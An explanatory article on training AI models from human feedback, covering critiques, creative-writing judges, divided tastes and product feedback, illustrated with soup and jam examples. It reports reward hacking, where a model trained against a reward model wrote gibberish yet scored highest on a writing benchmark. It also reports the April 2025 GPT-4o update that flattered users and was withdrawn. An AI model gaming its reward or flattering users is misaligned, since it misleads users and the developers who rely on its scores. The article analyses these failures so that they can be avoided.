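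Written criticism can improve the reward model instead of the output. Some reward models write a short critique of two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward them only for picking correctly, which a model can do half the time by guessing, however poor its critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reward the model when its critique resembles one that a person wrote. A model that picked the right soup recipe but praised it for its friendly tone would therefore get less credit. Since human critiques are scarce, a second model learns to predict this reward for pairs that have none. The resulting reward models did better on several benchmarks than ones trained only on which answer won.

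A developer can also add the criticism to the model's instructions instead of changing its weights. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that such methods can learn from fewer examples than retraining does, because a written comment contains much more information than a score or a choice. This is the natural first step for a household or a small project, and it is easy to undo.

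A model retrained on comments may apply them too widely. For example, someone who writes "less salt" about a soup made with salted stock doesn't want less salt in bread. *More Than a Score* (2026), which reviews uses of written feedback, describes a method that builds preference pairs from a comment and limits changes in unrelated contexts. Other recent methods it covers combine written critiques with numerical scores, and let the model learn from its successful revisions as well as its first attempts.

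But more detail doesn't always help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for how well they suited a purpose. Models that learned only from the overall rating predicted people's ratings better than models that first learned up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was bright, chaotic or funny, and then combined them.

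In a second experiment, the researchers built a target from three known qualities. This time, training on those three qualities beat training on the overall result, while training on the wrong qualities did much worse. A language-and-image model had supplied the scores for each quality, so errors in those scores may explain part of the first result. But the experiments do show that a fixed list of questions risks leaving out the qualities that determined the overall result. Comments avoid this by letting the person choose what to mention.

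### Can people say why they like a jam?

Comments are useful only if people know what pleased or bothered them. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) gives reason to doubt that they do. It compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of trained experts. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, each student tasted five jams of varying quality. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who had analysed the jams and 0.55 for the others.

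The usual explanation is that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jams to match. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose university courses, and either giving reasons or evaluating every course on every attribute moved their choices away from expert opinion. Evaluating every attribute also made students distinguish less between the courses, which is a reason to keep feedback forms short.

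People will even explain choices they didn't make. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly swapped it for another, and the tasters then explained why they had chosen the second jam. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the same trick with photographs of faces. So a fluent, sincere explanation may have little to do with what caused the choice.

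Newell and Shanks give two reasons for caution about the jam experiment. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so they could say what they were basing the ratings on, although they may just have been trying to look consistent. Most students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so later jams may have blurred their memories of earlier ones. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to settle the matter. Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for a question of taste, because a student who likes runny jam isn't mistaken. A developer who wants to please students should prefer the students' answers.

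There seems to be no large direct replication, but later work suggests when the effect appears. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people's judgements worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Judging a soup's flavour is closer to the intuitive task, and checking whether the recipe's steps are in a workable order is closer to the analytic one.

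How well people can explain their preferences also depends on their experience. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences on their own, and that thinking about reasons can disturb these preferences. Their study used posters, and the psychology blog post *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (Mind Hacks, 2013) points out that most of the students had little practice in talking about art. Experts' explanations tend to match their feelings. This favours asking designers about screens and cooks about recipes, and treating casual users' explanations with more caution.

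Larger studies of food give mixed results on whether a milder request, to tick descriptive words, changes how much people like a sample. *Lack of evidence that concurrent sensory product characterisation using CATA questions bias hedonic scores* (Jaeger, 2014) found no effect on liking in six studies with more than 700 people. But *Risk of hedonic bias in sensory co-elicitations* (Jaeger, Jin and colleagues, 2020) found that the choice of words changed liking in two of three studies, and lowered it when the words drew attention to particular features of a sample.

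Pointing out a fault should require less self-knowledge than explaining a taste. "This soup is watery" describes the soup, which other people can check, whereas "I liked it because of the cumin" is a theory about the taster's own mind. People seem able to describe food in their own words. Mahieu (2021) found that free comments distinguished products at least as well as checklists of words. A complaint can also be useful when the taster is wrong about its cause, because the cook can make the suggested change and see whether the soup improves.

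This reply is incomplete, because the students in the jam experiment wrote reasons for disliking jams as well as for liking them, and their ratings still got worse. Nobody has compared the two requests directly. Until someone does, it is safest to collect the overall rating first, ask for faults right after each soup, and let people leave the comment blank if they can't think of any.

### What "flat, too thick" might mean

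Suppose a taster rates a lentil soup 5 out of 9 and writes "flat, too thick". The pot holds 1.5 litres and contains 9 grams of salt, or 6 grams per litre. Adding 250 millilitres of water would thin it, but would also dilute the salt to 5.1 grams per litre and probably make the soup taste flatter. The water therefore needs 1.5 grams of salt to keep the soup as salty as it was. That deals with "too thick" and leaves two candidate changes for "flat":

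- Version A has the extra water and its salt, plus another 1.75 grams of salt, which brings the soup to 7 grams per litre.
- Version B has the extra water and its salt, plus a tablespoon of lemon juice.

A language model given only the comment would have to guess between them. Asking the taster "Do you mean it needs salt or acid?" may not help, because someone who can't tell will still give a plausible answer. Instead, the cook can pour a little of the original soup into two cups, thin both with the same lightly salted water, and add a pinch of salt to one and a few drops of lemon juice to the other. The taster tries them without knowing which is which and says which is less flat. This takes a couple of minutes, and the cook doesn't have to make another pot. If neither cup helps, "flat" means something else, perhaps that the cumin wasn't fried before it went in, and the next version should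 change that.

If someone corrects a recipe because the soup was "too thick," we need to ask the cook whether they followed it. If the recipe said to simmer the soup for 45 minutes with the lid on and the cook simmered it for an hour with the lid off, the recipe wasn't at fault. Training the model on a version with more water would teach it to write recipes that produce watery soup for everyone who follows them. The recipe should be corrected only if the cook followed it or if its wording made the mistake easy. In the second case, the correction should be to the sentence about the lid.

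Suppose the cook did follow the recipe and the taster picked the cup with lemon. The cook then makes version B and serves it beside the original in unlabelled bowls. If the taster prefers version B, the two recipes become a preference pair that differs only in water, salt and lemon. If the taster prefers the original, the comment was a poor guide, and a language model that automatically turned it into a preference pair would have ranked the two recipes in the wrong order.

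## Training on judgements of creative work without losing variety

When a developer trains a model to write stories, a reward model is used in place of readers, and it will be wrong about some stories. Readers also disagree with each other, and training a model on the scores of even a good judge can make it write nearly the same story every time.

### What gives the score

A scalar reward model, as used in standard RLHF, gives each story a single score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique and then a verdict, usually comparing two stories. Developers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the ending follows from an earlier detail", and have a language model score a story on each one. They can add pass-or-fail checks for requirements such as a word limit.

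Rubrics are easy to read and change, but a model can score well on one without writing well. WritingBench, a public test, has 1,239 requests with five criteria for each. When Jia and colleagues trained a model against a scalar reward model, some of its output turned into gibberish, but the model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than any other model they tested.

### A random text as the reference

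Jia and colleagues also trained a generative reward model to compare pieces of Chinese writing. They started from 30,000 preference pairs about writing and kept the 10,000 with a strong winner and a wide gap between the two texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet critiqued 1,000 of these pairs twice, once with the texts in each order. They kept the 500 pairs for which it picked the preferred text both times, and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate those critiques. They then trained it on more pairs, rewarding it with 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For each pair, the finished model writes criteria suited to the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.

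This judge can only compare, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every text. The researchers solved this as follows:

1. The model writes a group of texts, for example 16, for the same request.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares the texts with the reference. Those that beat it get a reward of 1, and the rest get −1.
4. If the rewards are too lopsided, the program drops the request for that round.

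If the reference is the sixth best of 16, five texts get a 1. If it is the third best, only two beat it, and the program drops the request. The researchers considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but the model would soon have surpassed it. One weakness of their method is that a story that barely beats the reference gets the same score as one far better.

| | Scalar reward model | Pairwise judge |
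|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Trained writer's score on the researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of the writer's output | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of needless self-explanation | 417 | 58 |

The model trained with the less accurate judge wrote better. Accuracy measures how often a judge is right about existing texts, but training pushes the model towards texts that the judge overrates, such as long ones. A more accurate judge can therefore do more harm if its mistakes are easier to exploit.

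The comparison has weaknesses because the two runs used different training algorithms as well as different judges, and the score on the researchers' test came from yet another reward model. People compared a second pair of writing models, both of which had first learned from examples. On 166 requests, they found the pairwise version better 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time.

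### Checking the requirements separately

A reward for writing quality can favour a story that doesn't follow the request. Suppose a user asks for at most 300 words, and the model writes three stories that score 7, 4 and 8, but the third is 450 words long. The third story is furthest above the average score of 6.3, so training would favour it most.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, subtract a penalty from every text that breaks a rule. The penalty is just large enough to put the best rule-breaker a fixed distance below the new average:

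penalty = (n × best rule-breaker's score + n × distance − sum of scores) / (n − number of rule-breakers)

With three stories and a distance of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5, so only the first story gains probability. If every story breaks a rule, the program drops the request.

The writing scores came from a scalar reward model trained on 200,000 human choices. Another language model turned each request into a checklist and passed a text only if it met every item. That strictness makes sense when a recipe must avoid nuts because of an allergy, but less so when a story runs a few words over its limit. The table shows results for a model with 32 billion parameters.

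| Reward used in training | Writing quality (WritingBench) | Following complex instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Checks only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| Quality with the adjusted penalty | 7.93 | 79.0% |

Training on either reward alone improved the quality it measured and damaged the other. The adjusted penalty improved both, though the writing scores come from the same benchmark that rewarded gibberish. On 200 requests, human evaluators preferred the new method's text to the quality-only model's 45.5% of the time, and to that of the model trained on the simple average 33.5% of the time. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which the results section doesn't explain.

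### A judge trained with screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model for stories. Professional screenwriters picked the better of two continuations in more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the reasons, and the researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which it picked the same continuation as the screenwriters regardless of which was shown first. They trained the reward model on these explanations, then trained it to judge the remaining pairs and further pairs for which several language models had agreed on the winner.

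On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. The researchers then used each to train a story-writing model, borrowing the random reference from Jia and colleagues. People comparing the two models' stories preferred the one from the model trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time. According to an appendix, the training preferences came from language models. This conflicts with the main text, so it is unclear how much the judge learned from screenwriters.

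In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained several judges on 43,827 pairs of stories and found that writing out reasons made a judge less accurate. A scalar model and a generative model that named only the winner both reached 78% accuracy, while a generative model that reasoned first reached 72%. That model was trained to imitate explanations but, unlike the judge in *Rewarding Creativity*, was not then trained further to give verdicts.

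The amount of data may also matter. Scalar models were the more accurate type in the two projects that trained them on tens of thousands of pairs or more, but did badly in the one that began with about 4,000 pairs. A small project therefore has more reason to try a judge that writes critiques, and should compare it with a scalar model on pairs kept out of training.

### How often judges pick the story readers prefer

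Fein and colleagues took their stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote on it. Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs of stories. They kept only pairs in which the winner had a clear lead in votes and was posted later, so that more time online couldn't explain its lead. Longer stories initially won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer stories won only half the time. The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs, as training on 395,000 pairs without the check on posting times gave an accuracy of only about 65%.

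*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find the best of four stories. The next table compares these tests with those of Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues.

| Test | Guessing | Best existing model | Best model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Reddit stories | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Two continuations, judged by screenwriters | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Two pieces of Chinese creative writing | 50% | 57% | 65% |
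| Four stories | 25% | 66% | 75% |

The task in the last row is harder than the one in the first, although the results look similar. If a judge's verdicts on different pairs were independent, it would have to judge about 87% of pairs correctly to find the best of four stories 66% of the time. But the right answers in that test came partly from language models. Four of them ranked the stories, and people checked the result or, when the models disagreed strongly, did the ranking themselves. Language-model judges may therefore score higher on this test than they would if readers alone had ranked the stories. Of the eight existing reward models tested, four did worse than guessing.

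*UniCreative* (2026) suggests progress. It reports that a judge that writes its own criteria for each request agreed with human choices 80.7% of the time, apparently on the Reddit stories. The existing models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

High accuracy on one kind of story may not carry over to another. Fein and colleagues had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained judge to pick the best and worst of each set. Human readers preferred the story picked as best over the one picked as worst only 56.4% of the time. Stories by the same AI model may differ less than stories by different people, which would make the choice harder, but a judge used in training has to compare stories by the same model. Five other writing tests used mostly AI-written text, and the judge's accuracy was 47% to 54% on four of them and 67% on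 the fifth.

A developer should therefore test a judge on stories from the model it will train. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for such a test. Its creative-writing part has 263 pairs of texts, matched in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours practising with the scoring guide, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance.

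### What judges like too much

Judges tend to overrate length, so a model trained on their judgements soon learns to write longer answers. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the model trained only on writing quality ended up averaging more than 1,400 tokens per answer. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) multiply each winning answer's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by the answer's own length. If two winners have 400 and 800 words, the longer one gets half its original reward. This suits chat, but it could stop a model that writes stories from developing a second scene.

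The order in which a judge sees two texts also affects its verdict. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs for Jia and colleagues, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Cao and colleagues show each pair to the judge in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes.

Language models also favour writing like their own. According to research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), model judges give higher scores than people do to text that the judges can easily predict. They also favour the typical style of AI over the less predictable style of human stories, and favour answers from related models, according to the same paper. In *StoryAlign*, existing judges were much less accurate when a person had written the best story and AI had written the others. Xia and colleagues' judge did better in these cases, but about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs set a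 human story against an AI rewrite, so it may partly have learned to recognise AI text.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI scores for stories whose authorship was hidden. The scores differed significantly on all 11 aspects of creativity, and the AI still favoured AI-written stories.

The wording of the question can also mislead a judge. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the trained models failed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was more creative, although they had passed it before that training. Given scrambled text, some favoured the story in one position. Adding a few scrambled stories to a judge's test is an easy way to catch this.

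### Why many systems compare stories

*UniCreative* and the systems of Jia, Li, Cao and their co-authors all use a judge that compares two texts. The main argument for this is that fiction has no fixed standard that would make a score of 8 mean the same thing for every story. A comparison doesn't need one, because both stories answer the same request. *UniCreative* adds that comparing makes it harder for a model to gain reward through length alone. Scores can also be too coarse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the AI judge gave every AI-written story the same score on some aspects, so those scores could not have guided training.

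The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should see one story at a time or two. Fein and colleagues' scalar model did as well as their pairwise ones, and Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive style swayed judges more when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. Scalar models usually learn from comparisons too, so a developer can collect side-by-side choices of stories before deciding which kind of judge to use.

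### When 60% love chilli

Even a judge that predicted every vote correctly could steer training towards the wrong output. Suppose 60% of users love chilli and 40% hate it, and a model can write a recipe for hot, mild or plain lentil soup. The table shows how much each group enjoys each soup, out of 10. The last column counts the votes each soup would win if 100 users chose between each pair.

| Soup | Chilli lovers (60%) | Chilli haters (40%) | Average enjoyment | Votes won |
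|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 120 |
| Mild | 7 | 6 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Plain | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 80 |

The mild soup has the highest average, although neither group likes it best. Pooled side-by-side choices favour the hot soup, which 40% of users can't enjoy at all. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry formula always ranks options by votes won when it pools choices from people with different tastes. This rank-point count, usually called the Borda count, is the one that favoured the red-lentil timing.

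"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need it.

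The voting rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the chilli haters say they prefer mild soup to plain, the mild soup wins all 100 votes in that pair and 140 in total, so it beats the hot soup. The haters then get a soup they rate 6 instead of one they rate 0.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on chatbot data that mixed judgements about helpfulness with judgements about avoiding harm. The ranges showed where the two conflicted, and marking down answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful ones. Such a model might give the hot soup a wide range, which would be a signal to ask users about chilli before choosing a recipe.

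### Finding out whether there are two groups

A developer who sees only pooled votes may not know that the two groups exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using two equal groups with opposite tastes. If half the users like heat as much as the other half dislike it, votes on every pair of soups split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about chilli. Adding more users would not reveal the groups if each user makes only one choice between two soups.

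Asking each person to pick the best of three soups distinguishes divided tastes from indifference. Suppose the chilli lovers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula are 2 for the hot soup, 0 for the mild and −2 for the plain, and the haters' scores are the reverse. Then 44% of people pick the hot soup, 44% the plain and only 12% the mild. If nobody cared, each soup would get a third of the votes. This method requires cooking a third soup, and the general proof assumes a very large number of users, enough variety among the options, and tastes that are a weighted sum of known features such as heat and saltiness.

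When raters form groups of 60% and 40%, pooled pairs can give a clue that their tastes differ. In the chilli example, all three pairs split 60–40. If everyone shared one taste and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, two such splits would imply a 69–31 split between hot and plain. But the same votes would appear if everyone preferred hotter soup and pressed the wrong button 40% of the time.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for an even split. People may have firm but opposite tastes, they may answer at random, or they may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. An anonymous code for each rater helps tell these apart, because a developer can then ask the same person twice.

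| Cause of a 50–50 split | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Chooses "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with firm tastes | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real votes usually mix all three. The lasting part of the disagreement is

lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two people disagree − rate at which one person changes their answer)

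If two people disagree about a pair of soups half the time and individuals change their answers 10% of the time, the method gives a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the split reflects taste. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information when many people have no preference, personalising when lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise averaging out the noise. They tested the method only on artificial data. The method also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, so someone who remembers their first choice and sticks to it would look like a person with firm tastes. Serving the two soups again a week later, in unlabelled bowls, would reduce this problem.

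The same check could help explain why designers agreed with reviewers only about half the time when choosing between two screens. If each designer makes the same choices when asked again, they have different tastes. If not, the screens were probably too similar.

### One model for everyone, or several

A developer who finds two groups can train a model for each. Chidambaram and colleagues do this without asking anyone which group they belong to:

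1. Start with several copies of the model.
2. Estimate how well each copy predicts each rater's choices.
3. Train each copy mainly on the raters it predicts best.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups settle.

This requires several choices from each rater, or choices among more than two options. In the chilli example, a model for each group would give chilli lovers a soup they rate 10 and chilli haters one they rate 9. The average rating would be 9.6, compared with 6.6 for the best single soup.

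If only one model is possible, the developer has to decide how to weigh the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) recommends the highest average across groups, but notes that anonymous choices can't reveal it. Even a little information about the raters improves the result. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest loss that any group suffers compared with its own favourite. This rule picks the mild soup, with which the lovers and the haters each lose 3 points. With the hot soup, the haters lose 9, and with the plain one, the lovers lose 7.

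Both rules choose the mild soup here, but they can differ. If the mild soup were bland and both groups rated it 4, its average would be the lowest of the three, and the first rule would choose the hot soup. The second rule would still choose the mild one, because its largest loss would be 6. The second rule can therefore choose a compromise that nobody likes much, because it avoids leaving one group with a soup it can't eat.

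Many differences in taste don't require training separate models. The model can ask whether the user likes chilli, or suggest serving the chilli in a bowl on the table. Serving ingredients separately would also have worked for some of the differences in Google's tastings, but not for the cayenne, which was baked into the cookies.

A judge can also use personal information. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model and human raters scored pairs of answers using criteria written for a particular person, and they agreed on the better answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were easy, since people gave the good answers an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the bad ones 0.12. The result still suggests that judges can apply a person's criteria once they have them, but finding out someone's criteria for stories is harder.

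### How training narrows what a model writes

Using separate models doesn't guarantee variety, because each can still keep giving its users similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

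*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people who give feedback. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, even between answers of equal quality. Suppose the reward contains a small bonus for being typical:

reward = quality + a × log(probability under the starting model)

RLHF with the usual penalty β for moving away from the starting model then leads to

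new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a/β) × exp(quality / β)

For example, the starting model might write three equally good soup recipes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If a is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and training changes these probabilities to 92%, 7% and 1%. The third recipe almost disappears, even though no rater disliked it.

Training can also narrow the output without any such bias. If one soup is only 0.1 points better than another that was equally common before training, and β is 0.02, training makes the better one exp(5), or about 150, times as likely as the other. A larger β preserves more variety, but also more of the starting model's faults.

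*Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed models through successive stages of training to check whether judges become narrower along with the writers, which would make each round of training worse. The models' stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories barely changed. Using a trained model as a judge therefore adds little to the loss of variety, beyond the effect of the preference for predictable text that judges already have.

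### Getting the variety back

The simplest remedy needs no training. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers at once, each with its probability, for example "five jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". This produces a range of jokes, whereas a request for one tends to produce the most typical. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, by the researchers' measure. A cook can do the same by asking for five lentil soups and choosing one. The method can't recover variety that training has removed completely.

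Training can also reward variety. Cao and colleagues have the model write a group of answers to each request, and each answer's reward has two parts:

total = reward from the comparison + λ × distance bonus

The comparison pairs each answer with one other from the group. For the bonus, a program turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how far each is from the average of its subgroup. The most unusual answer gets a bonus of 1 and the most typical gets 0. If all the answers are nearly the same, none gets a bonus, since the differences would be trivial.

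The researchers tested this on small models that play fictional characters. The answers to one prompt formed about 30% more clusters than after ordinary training, and the researchers also report better quality. But losing answers can also get the bonus. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a loser that is very far from the average, such as a lentil soup with toothpaste, gets more than a typical winner once λ exceeds 2. It is safer to give the bonus only to answers that win their comparison or pass a minimum standard.

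*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to preserve variety by giving a preference pair more weight when the preferred response is unusual for its prompt. An unusual story therefore gains influence only if it was also judged better than the other story in its pair. The researchers report that quality fell very little. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, produced stories about as varied as a collection written by people, and similar in quality to those from the leading models they tested.

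A developer can measure the trade-off by generating 16 recipes for the same request before and after training, counting the distinct dishes in each set, and having people rate a mixed sample without knowing which model wrote each recipe. The average rating of single recipes can exaggerate how much variety reduces enjoyment. In the chilli example, a model that always writes the mild soup averages 6.6, while one that writes the hot, mild and plain soups equally often averages 6.0. But if the second model shows each user all three recipes and users pick the one they like best, average enjoyment rises to 9.6. Choosing works for chilli because users can see it in the list of ingredients, but it works less well for differences they can't detect until they have cooked the soup.

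## Reading feedback from products in use

A recipe app gets feedback from its users, most of whom will never attend a tasting, when they click thumbs up or down, ask for another version, copy the recipe or type "that's far too salty". These signals are easy to collect and come from real requests, but each has several possible causes.

### What each signal costs the user

| Signal | Cost | Who probably gives it | What else could explain it |
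|---|---|---|---|
| "Which response do you prefer?" | Reading two answers | People with time, or in a hurry to dismiss the question | Length, position, which answer loaded first |
| Thumbs up | One click | Delighted or habitually polite people | Flattery |
| Thumbs down | One click, often followed by a form | Annoyed people | A slow app |
| Regeneration | A click and a wait | People who are browsing | Curiosity about other good versions |
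| Copy or download | One click | People who plan to use the result | Taking it elsewhere to check or repair |
| Edit | Effort and some skill | People who need the result | Adapting a good recipe to one household |
| Follow-up message | Typing a sentence | People who are still interested | A new wish, or a change of subject |

The third column is mostly guesswork. A developer can test it by asking a random sample of users for their opinion and comparing the answers of those who normally give the signal with the answers of those who don't.

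Regeneration is especially ambiguous for recipes and pictures, because a user may like the first lentil soup recipe and still want to see another. The user's next actions help explain why they regenerated. Someone who goes back and saves the first recipe was probably browsing, while someone who regenerates four times and leaves probably wasn't satisfied.

The design of the buttons also affects the results. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline for interface designers, describes a dialogue box that asks for reasons when a user presses thumbs down. Complaining therefore takes more effort than praising. If a developer removes the box, complaints may rise even though the recipes have not changed.

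Most people press neither thumbs up nor thumbs down. If 1,000 people receive a recipe, and 20 press thumbs up and 5 press thumbs down, the approval rate is 80%, but it is based on only 2.5% of the users.

### What companies collect in 2026

According to Google's *Feedback* page for AI Studio, its site for developers, users can rate responses with a thumbs up or down, write comments and occasionally choose between two side-by-side responses to their own prompt. Google records the conversation, any uploaded files, the model's settings and the options shown in any side-by-side choice. It uses the feedback to develop its products and models.

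OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training. If they then rate a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

Google tells users not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or personal information. Under this rule, someone who asks for a diet plan because of kidney disease should not rate it, so the ratings will underrepresent the people for whom a bad plan matters most.

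### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including one that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The account gives no separate figures for each change, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

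Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing the results with the old version. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But training had just rewarded the model for approval, so approval could rise whether or not the answers had become more useful. People enjoy praise for a business plan immediately, but may take months to find out that the plan was bad. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

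Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly name flattery as a problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. It decided that the good results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. A developer of a recipe app can take a similar precaution by having a few cooks read 50 new recipes before each release. Anyone who trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should also judge the result by a measure not used in training. The hindsight study of shopping advice found the same gap between immediate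 satisfaction and real value.

### Public arenas

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare answers from two models. According to the site's *FAQ*, Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, which are calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these votes and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants privately and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

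The highest of many scores is partly luck, as with the yogurts. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company with many entries can benefit from noise. The margins imply a typical error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points above their average.

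The error shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes after release eliminate it. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues also report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

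When a company tests several variants of a model and picks the one voters like most, new votes correct for luck in that variant's score, but not for its having been picked because it pleases voters. Arena thinks helping companies find their best model this way is useful. That depends on whether a visitor's quick choice matches what users need. In a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that one Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference.

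Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of that data. In their experiment, raising the share of arena data in training from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that the win rate would rise as much with human voters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

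Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it publishes a list of retired models and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw an unreleased one. Arena has not met the researchers' main request, which was to publish every score.

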